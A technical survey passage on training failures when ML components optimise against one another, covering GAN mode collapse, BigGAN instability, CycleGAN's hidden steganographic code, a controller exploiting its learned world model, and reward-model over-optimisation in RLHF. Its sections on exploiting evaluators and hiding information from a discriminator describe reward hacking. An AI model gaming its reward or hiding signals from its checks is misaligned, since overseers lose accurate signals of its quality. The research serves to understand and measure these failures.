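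Real discriminators have limited capacity and may detect less. Huang and colleagues point out that the ordinary loss only trains the discriminator to separate real from generated images. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just past that boundary, however similar they are. R3GAN's paired loss keeps a boundary near every real image. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and others that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, while the paired loss has none. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds a good solution.

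Researchers therefore measure variety separately. If they know the modes, they can count how many are covered, as Metz and colleagues did with a digit classifier. But a count alone can also be misleading. In tests reported in *VEEGAN* (2017), an ordinary GAN on a ring of clusters scored 99.3% for sample quality while covering only one cluster. An unrolled GAN covered 7.6 clusters on average, but its sample quality was only 35.6%. The unrolled GAN's result is much worse than the one Metz and colleagues reported for their own ring, and VEEGAN is a rival method, but the comparison still shows that quality and coverage have to be measured together.

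Nobody has a list of the modes for photographs, so *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposes a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about even, even though a year has 365 days. Similarly, a generator that produces $N$ images with equal probability is quite likely to repeat one within about $\sqrt{N}$ samples. Frequent duplicates in samples of 400 would therefore suggest about 160,000 distinct images. The estimate fails if the generator strongly favours a few images. If one image has a probability of 10%, a sample of 20 contains it at least twice in 61% of cases, however many other images the generator can make. The paper argues that such unevenness would itself be a failure of training.

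### A perfect discriminator leaves little to learn from

Collapse involves a discriminator that lags behind, but training the discriminator to its optimum after every change in the generator doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

Generated images, like real ones, lie on a thin sheet within the space of all pixel patterns, because the generator usually computes them from far fewer random numbers than an image has pixels. Two such sheets almost never coincide over a sizeable region, so a perfect discriminator exists that outputs 1 on the real sheet and 0 on the generated one and is flat around almost every point of both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close the sheets are. For example, if the real data fill a line segment and the generated data fill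 a parallel one at distance $\theta$, the divergence is the same at $\theta = 10$ as at $\theta = 0.001$, so it gives the generator no direction in which to move.

Arjovsky and Bottou then bounded the gradient for a discriminator that is only nearly perfect. If its output and slope together differ from those of the perfect one by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

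where $M$ limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights $\theta$. As $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the bound falls from $0.11M$ to $0.001M$.

To test this, they trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images already looked very good. In one case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. Choosing the discriminator with the best classification score would therefore have left the generator with the one it could learn least from.

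The usual alternative, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$, has a different weakness. With the best discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou proved, its updates follow the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is very large if the generator makes images that don't occur in the data, but fairly small if it leaves some out. For a generator that makes only perfect threes, it is just $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. This would explain why GANs often make convincing images with little variety. The second term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. However, the formula assumes that the distributions overlap, and the first half of the paper argues that this is rare for images. In the experiments, this loss produced gradients that grew larger and noisier as the discriminator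 improved, and the updates made the images worse.

Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding noise to both real and generated images, so that their distributions overlap and no discriminator can separate them perfectly. Later GANs use gradient penalties to similar effect. According to Huang and colleagues, Roth and others showed that penalising the discriminator's slope on real and generated images approximates adding noise to each.

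Mode collapse still occurs. In Huang and colleagues' 2025 experiment with 1,000 modes, a generator trained with the ordinary loss missed about 300, even with both penalties. Later that year, *GAS*, which uses adversarial training to help diffusion models generate images in well-chosen steps, listed mode collapse as a fault of the standard losses and used R3GAN's paired loss instead.

### Training collapse in BigGAN

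Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, scaled up an existing GAN to make BigGAN, which generates ImageNet photographs of a requested class. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which rewards images that a pretrained classifier recognises with confidence. Increasing the batch size from 256 images to 2,048 raised the score from 52.5 to 76.9, and a wider network and other changes raised it to 99.3. But the final version broke down after about 165,000 updates, and its images went from their best quality to their worst within a few hundred updates. The original GAN had trained for a million updates without breaking down.

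Brock and colleagues tracked many statistics of the weights, gradients and losses, looking for a warning sign of the collapse. The most informative were the three largest singular values of each weight matrix. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. In the generator, a few layers, typically including the first, had singular values that grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. The discriminator's singular values also grew, with frequent spikes, but at the collapse they jumped rather than exploded.

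Brock and colleagues limited the exploding values, which looked like a cause of the collapses, either with a penalty or by clamping them. This stopped the explosion but not the collapses. Constraining the discriminator with an $R_1$ gradient penalty of strength 10 did make training stable, but it lowered the Inception Score by 45%. At strength 1, the weakest setting that prevented sudden collapse, the score was still 20% lower. Applying dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to the discriminator had a similar effect.

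They also went back to weights saved 10,000 or 20,000 updates before a collapse and continued training from there with one thing changed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for either network or both | Immediate collapse |
| Lower learning rate for the generator | Later collapse in some runs, but no further improvement |
| Lower learning rate for the discriminator | Immediate collapse |
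| More discriminator updates per generator update | No effect, or later collapse with poor training |
| Frozen generator | The discriminator stays stable and its loss slowly falls towards zero |
| Frozen discriminator | The generator collapses at once, and the discriminator's loss rises above 300 from a normal range of 0 to 3 |

Doubling the learning rates caused a collapse here, although training is normally stable when it uses those rates from the start. The two freezing experiments don't predict the joint run either. The discriminator was stable alone and the generator was not, yet the pair had trained together successfully for a long time.

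Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator must stay close to optimal for the current generator. This is compatible with Arjovsky and Bottou's result because BigGAN divides every weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how steep the discriminator can be. The best discriminator under such a limit can still give the generator a useful gradient.

They concluded more broadly that stability comes from the interaction between the networks, not from either one alone. The experiments support this, although a strong enough constraint on the discriminator alone does prevent collapse. They found out how strong that constraint has to be, and how much it reduces quality, only when they trained the two networks together.

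The training data also affect stability. BigGAN's discriminator classified over 98% of its training images correctly but only 50–55% of new real images, so it had largely memorised the training set. Brock and colleagues suspected that this memorisation caused the spikes. They reasoned that once the discriminator classifies every real image correctly and confidently, those images stop contributing to its gradient, and the generated images push its outputs down until it suddenly misclassifies many real ones. However, fixes based on this explanation didn't help. On a dataset of 292 million images, which is much harder to memorise, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates without heavy regularisation.

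In practice, the BigGAN researchers let the collapse happen and used the weights saved just before it. Huang and colleagues' later results fit the memorisation explanation. When they penalised the discriminator's gradient only on real images, some runs failed because its gradient on generated images exploded, which they cite earlier studies as attributing to memorised real images. Their model, R3GAN, adds a second penalty on generated images, but it differs from BigGAN in many other ways, so we don't know whether that penalty would have prevented BigGAN's collapse.

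### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

CycleGAN, which Zhu and others published in 2017, translates images between two domains without needing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and the other, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Two discriminators compare the results with real maps and real photographs. An additional cycle loss requires each image to survive the round trip:

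$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

The designers hoped that reconstructing the photograph from the map would make the map depict what is in the photograph. The reconstruction was suspiciously accurate. Black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the generated maps, they found a fine pattern in the apparently empty areas that real maps lacked. To check that $G$ used it, they added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

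$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information was therefore in the faint pattern, not the visible map.

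They then edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made $G$ reconstruct both trees. Adding one of the changes to the map of a different photograph sometimes produced no tree, so the pattern for a tree depends on the rest of the image.

The combination of losses rewards this code. Many photographs that differ in roof colour or the position of trees correspond to the same map, so a map with no hidden information can't support an exact reconstruction. The cycle loss penalises $F$ for leaving out these details, and the discriminator penalises it for drawing them visibly. A faint pattern avoids both penalties. Raising or not raising each colour value by one level stores one bit, so a 256 by 256 colour image can hold about 25 kilobytes, as much as a small compressed photograph.

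Training $F$ on the cycle loss resembles an adversarial attack, a search for a tiny change to an input that makes a network produce a chosen output. An ordinary attack leaves the target network fixed, but the cycle loss also trains $G$. Chu and colleagues attacked $G$ directly and could make it produce a chosen photograph from virtually any map. The changes needed for a convincing attack shrank during training, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns.

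Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that $F$ wouldn't need to hide them. *StegoGAN* (2024) treats the hiding as a known property of CycleGAN-based methods and uses the hidden information to stop the translator from adding objects that have no counterpart in the source image.

### Were these effects predictable?

Mode collapse partly supports the objection that all these behaviours follow from the joint objectives and surprised people only because they hadn't thought the objectives through. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in 2014, and the argument about a fixed discriminator requires only the losses and the order of the updates. But from that argument one can predict only that variety may shrink, not by how much. With the same losses, the generator covered 31 or 628 modes depending on the size of the discriminator.

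Chu and colleagues remark that CycleGAN's strategy is less surprising than it looks, because a perfect one-to-one translation between photographs and maps is impossible. But the objective alone doesn't determine how the networks will handle that impossibility. $F$ could have dropped the roof details and accepted a higher cycle loss. An ideal discriminator would have rejected the pattern that encoded them, since real maps don't contain it. The code developed because the actual discriminator failed to suppress it and $G$ could learn to read it. Even in hindsight, this way of predicting the code starts from the combined losses. Someone who tested $F$ only for realistic maps and $G$ only on real maps would have found no code.

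The objection fails for BigGAN. Training with the same kind of objective was stable with smaller batches and with a larger dataset. Brock and colleagues found no consistent threshold at which a run collapsed, even with the full record of the singular values.

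## What happens when one component is optimised against another

Both networks were still learning when BigGAN collapsed and when CycleGAN developed its hidden code. If one network is frozen, the pair can't cycle like the two learners in the $xy$ game, because only one of them is changing. But a component that searches for the best score from a frozen evaluator or simulator tends to end at inputs for which the frozen component's output is wrong. Over-optimisation means raising the learned score until the true quantity it stands for falls. An actor is optimised against its critic in a similar way, although a critic that keeps learning can correct some of its errors.

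### How a search selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true value of exactly 0. A learned evaluator scores every plan with an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the planner picks the plan with the highest score. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the evaluator overestimates the chosen plan's value by about 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the overestimate rises to about 3.9. Testing the evaluator on randomly drawn plans would not reveal this problem, because its errors on those plans average zero.

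If the plans differ in value, the search still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a score $\hat{x}$ that is the sum of a true value $X$ and an independent error $Z$. If both are normal with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If $X$ and $Z$ have equal variance, a high score is on average half real value and half error. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so a longer search does no harm.

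A second evaluator scores 999 plans out of 1,000 exactly right. The remaining plan has a true value of $-5$ but gets a score of 10. This evaluator's average absolute error is only 0.015, against 0.80 for the noisy evaluator. The table gives the expected true value of the plan the planner chooses, assuming the values of ordinary plans follow the standard normal distribution.

| Plans compared | Noisy evaluator | Mostly exact evaluator |
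|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −5.00 |

The evaluator with the much smaller average error works better in a short search but gives very bad results in a long one. To choose between the two evaluators, an engineer has to know how long the other component will search and how large the rare errors are.

### A controller trained inside a learned game

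Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. The design descends from Schmidhuber's 1990 systems, which rewarded the controller for producing outcomes the world model failed to predict. In the 2018 work, the controller is rewarded for surviving instead.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent's three components in sequence. First they recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. A vision network $V$ learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, $z$. A memory network $M$ then learned to predict a probability distribution for the next $z$ from the current $z$, the action and its memory of earlier frames. Neither network received the game's score. Finally, an evolutionary search adjusted a very small controller $C$, which computes each action as a linear function of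 $z$ and $M$'s internal state.

In the game, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber consider the task solved at an average score above 750. They also trained $M$ to predict whether the player dies in the next frame. $M$ could then replace the game, so $C$ trained without playing the real one.

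In early experiments, the controller $C$ learned to move so that the monsters simulated by the learned model $M$ never shot in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements extinguished it, which cannot happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that $C$ also receives $M$'s internal state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory, so the search can find ways to manipulate that state directly.

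They addressed this by making the imagined game more random. A temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the program samples from $M$'s predicted distribution. At $\tau = 0.1$, the program almost always takes the most likely outcome. The table shows the average scores and their standard deviations.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
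| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than random actions. At $\tau = 0.1$, the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the agent did, so the controllers didn't need a clever exploit. As $\tau$ rose from 0.10 to 1.15, the score inside the model fell by more than half while the real score rose more than fivefold.

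Randomness helps because an exploit that depends on one exact sequence of predictions stops working when the predictions vary. Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber tune the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, but they had to play the real game to find the best value because it could not be determined from scores inside the model.

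The same kinds of component caused no such problem when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for a car-racing task in the real environment and used $V$ and $M$ only to describe the current situation. The controller scored 632 with $V$ alone and 906 with both networks, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. The networks surely made errors here too, but exploiting those errors would not have increased the controller's reward, which came from the real track.

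### Objective mismatch

$V$ and $M$ trained for accurate compression and prediction, while $C$ trained for survival. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that $V$ reproduced the brick patterns on the walls of the fireball game, which don't matter, and failed to reproduce the road tiles of the racing game, which do. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this general problem and measured it in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Such an agent solves two separate problems in turn:

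$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big]$$

Model-based reinforcement learning solves two optimisation problems. In the first, it adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to give high probability to the next states $s'$ that followed the recorded states $s$ and actions $a$, without using the reward $r$. In the second, it picks the sequence of actions with the highest reward according to the model.

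Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. For each, they compared the likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts, with the reward the planner earned using the model. Better prediction tended to go with more reward when they measured likelihood on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states and actions. Whether a model's likelihood is informative about the agent's reward therefore depends on the test data.

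During the training of individual cart models, reward peaked at a very different point from where prediction error on held-out data was lowest. For some types of model, reward later declined while the error was still slowly improving. An engineer who kept the model with the lowest held-out error, as is usual, would not have kept the best one for planning.

In the most direct test, Lambert and colleagues started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher. The planned actions looked much the same except around a single time step. The test shows that a model with a good likelihood can still produce a low reward, but not how often this happens, because ordinary training doesn't search for bad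 models in this way.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to data close to an expert's path. This helped the cart agent when data were scarce. The method requires the best path in advance, and an agent usually hasn't found it yet. Models trained too narrowly around that path did worse, because the planner strayed from it and the model couldn't predict what happened there. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), still describes how best to learn the model as unresolved.

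### From model error to value error

Some information about the model alone does yield a guarantee for the agent, but it has to concern the largest error. Fix a policy and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly. Let $p$ be the real distribution of the next state and $\hat{p}$ the model's, and suppose that in every state the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to any event. Let $V$ be the policy's real value and $\hat{V}$ its value inside the model. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

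$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}\big[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\big]$$

Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the size of the first term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in any state. Solving for that largest gap gives

$$\max_s |V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

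With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and an error $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the bound is 99. No policy can have a value above 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, the model's error has to be about 0.01% or less.

The bound is pessimistic, but small errors can do this much damage. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and has a 1% chance per step of a crash that ends all further reward. A simulator that leaves out crashes gives a value of 100. The true value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \cdot 0.99)$, or about 50.

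If the error stays below $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the best policy inside the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound. Engineers rarely know the maximum error. They can measure the average error on recorded data, but the optimised policy determines which states the agent visits, and it may lead the agent to the very states where the error is large. Ha and Schmidhuber trained $M$ on recordings of random play, which contained few of the situations that a trained controller brings about.

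### Value equivalence

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a model by the calculations that an agent performs with it. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, an agent repeatedly applies the Bellman update to its current value estimate $v$:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Given a set of policies and a set of functions $v$, a model is value equivalent to the environment if the model and the environment give the same result for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets.

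A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every next state. Suppose an action leads to state A or B with equal probability, and their values are 0 and 10. A model that always predicts a third state, C, with a value of 5, produces the same update. A value-equivalent model can also leave out wall patterns if no function in the set depends on them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical methods fit a model without considering how it will be used, and may therefore use capacity on such details.

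Grimm argues that the principle explains the success of several earlier agents, including MuZero, which plans in games without being given their rules. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and good moves, and doesn't require it to reproduce the screen.

The guarantee covers only the chosen policies and functions. In the example, if the agent later revises its estimate for A to 4, the correct average becomes 7, but the model still gives 5 unless the value of C changes too. Enlarging the sets removes such errors, but the model can then ignore less detail. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, a value-equivalent model must give the right probability for every next state. The principle therefore directs a model's limited capacity to where the agent needs it, but an optimiser that moves outside the chosen set of policies can still run into errors.

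In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) removed the mismatch by training the model and policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the reward the policy will earn in the real environment. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions look fake. Their practical algorithm follows the bound only loosely. It matched earlier methods and did better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration. The drawback is that the system resembles a GAN. Its components are trained together, and it is again unclear whether they will converge.

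### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Many recent agents belong to the Dreamer family. *DreamTest* (2026) describes the design as a world model with a hidden state that summarises the situation. During training, one part of the model infers this state from real observations, and another learns to predict it without the current observation. The agent then generates whole imagined episodes using only the predicting part, and the policy trains on them.

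Dreamer differs from the 2018 agent mainly in where its data come from. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the policy that Dreamer trains in imagination also collects the real experience. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the model, its next real episodes contain the states where the model was wrong, and the model can learn from them. Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed such a loop for harder tasks. The loop corrects errors only after the policy has acted on them in the real environment.

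*Efficient Adaptation* still counts objective mismatch as a weakness of these agents. On a single fixed task, the loop makes the mismatch tolerable, because the model has to be accurate only in the states the current policy visits. When the environment suddenly changes, a model fitted so closely to the old behaviour hinders the agent. Researchers have tried keeping several replay buffers, or sampling from them with different priorities, so that the model and the policy learn from different data.

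*DreamTest* uses a world model to test a trained agent. The model predicts whether the agent will fail from a given starting configuration, and a search looks for configurations where it predicts failure. This search also selects the model's errors, but here they are mostly false alarms, which testers can expose by running the configuration in the real environment. Configurations that the model wrongly rates as safe are harder to find, because the search passes over them.

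### The laws of reward-model over-optimisation

The best measurements of the problem come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model, here called the policy, is trained to raise the reward model's score. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and its scores were treated as the true reward.

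They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change. For both methods they measured the distance from the initial policy as

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the initial distribution of answers. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold reward $R$ starts at 0 for the initial policy. The fitted laws contain two constants: $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains wear off.

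$R$ peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-$n$ and $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$ for reinforcement learning. The rest of the table follows from these slopes.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward $R(d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
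| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which all gains are lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The constants differ between the two methods. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The reward then peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. At 60,000 answers it has fallen to 1.16, while the proxy score is still rising.

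For reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. Estimating $\alpha/\beta$ as 3.3 when it is really 3 puts the predicted peak 35% too far out, compared with 10% for best-of-$n$. But the curve is flat near its top, so stopping at the predicted peak would give a reward only about 6% below the maximum.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ law using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000. The constants also change smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ works for all sizes and only $\beta$ changes, so measurements at a few sizes can be used to predict the result at others. The joint result is therefore predictable here, but the prediction starts from measurements of the pair, which require optimising a policy against the proxy for a while and checking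 the true reward.

The proxy's score was harder to model than the gold reward. This is inconvenient because the proxy's score is the one an engineer can see during training.

Other experiments showed how far the constants carry over to new conditions:

- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.
- Reinforcement learning used up far more distance than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so $d$ can't serve to compare the two methods.
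- A penalty on the distance had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as two kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the first evaluator above, reduces the gain from each step but can't make the reward fall, so they assign it to $\alpha$. They attribute most of $\beta$, which makes the reward fall, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. They also warn that the laws may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, and that a gold model can't show how far human labels differ from what people actually want.

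The exact form of the laws remains open. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning law to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. That law fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well.

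### How much data buys, and whether retraining helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards. The gain $\Delta$ over the initial policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

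Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the probability that a given answer suits a given prompt. The data limit arises because the best estimate for an answer that appears in no comparison is the average reward. Only the compared answers, of which there are at most $2M$, offer a chance to do better, and the best of $m$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

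More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. As a guide to how far to optimise, the formula also suggests that $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ over the same range, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, curves in $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. With larger proxies, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The tests clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers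 from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the law holds when the policy itself is trained.

Collecting new comparisons during training could change the picture. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if developers retrain the reward model $k$ times on fresh answers from the current policy. Each round covers a distance of $d/k$ and gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, so together the rounds give

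$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak at $k$ times the old distance, with $k$ times the old reward. This result assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that distances add up. Those assumptions can't hold for large $k$, because ten rounds would multiply the best achievable reward by ten. Gao and colleagues expected the law to break down for very short rounds and left the test to others. Aouad and colleagues also list adaptive collection of comparisons as future work. Retraining the reward model also turns a frozen component into a co-trained one, so the fixed-target analysis no longer applies to the run as a whole.

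### When the more accurate reward model teaches worse

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a policy gives answer A or answer B with probability ½ each. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank A first, but the gradient that moves the policy towards A is proportional to the difference between the scores, so it is 50 times larger with the second model.

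Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers the current policy is likely to give. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly the same score to every likely answer. A model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, provided it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. (This second result holds for a simplified policy with a separate weight for each answer.)

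An experiment to test the theory used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own answers; the rest came from a public dataset. A sixth model kept the ground truth's ranking but squeezed its scores closer together. All scores had the same overall scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
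|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at $-0.51$ with accuracy on the public dataset. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. They caution that accuracy doesn't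 always correlate negatively with the increase.

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. When training used a proxy reward, the true reward levelled off sooner than when training used the ground truth, and it sometimes fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer may therefore prefer a different reward model for a short run than for a long one.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and none was best for every language model. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own score the most, without a matching gain in true reward. Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of outputs, so variance is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

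### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first such benchmark, correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

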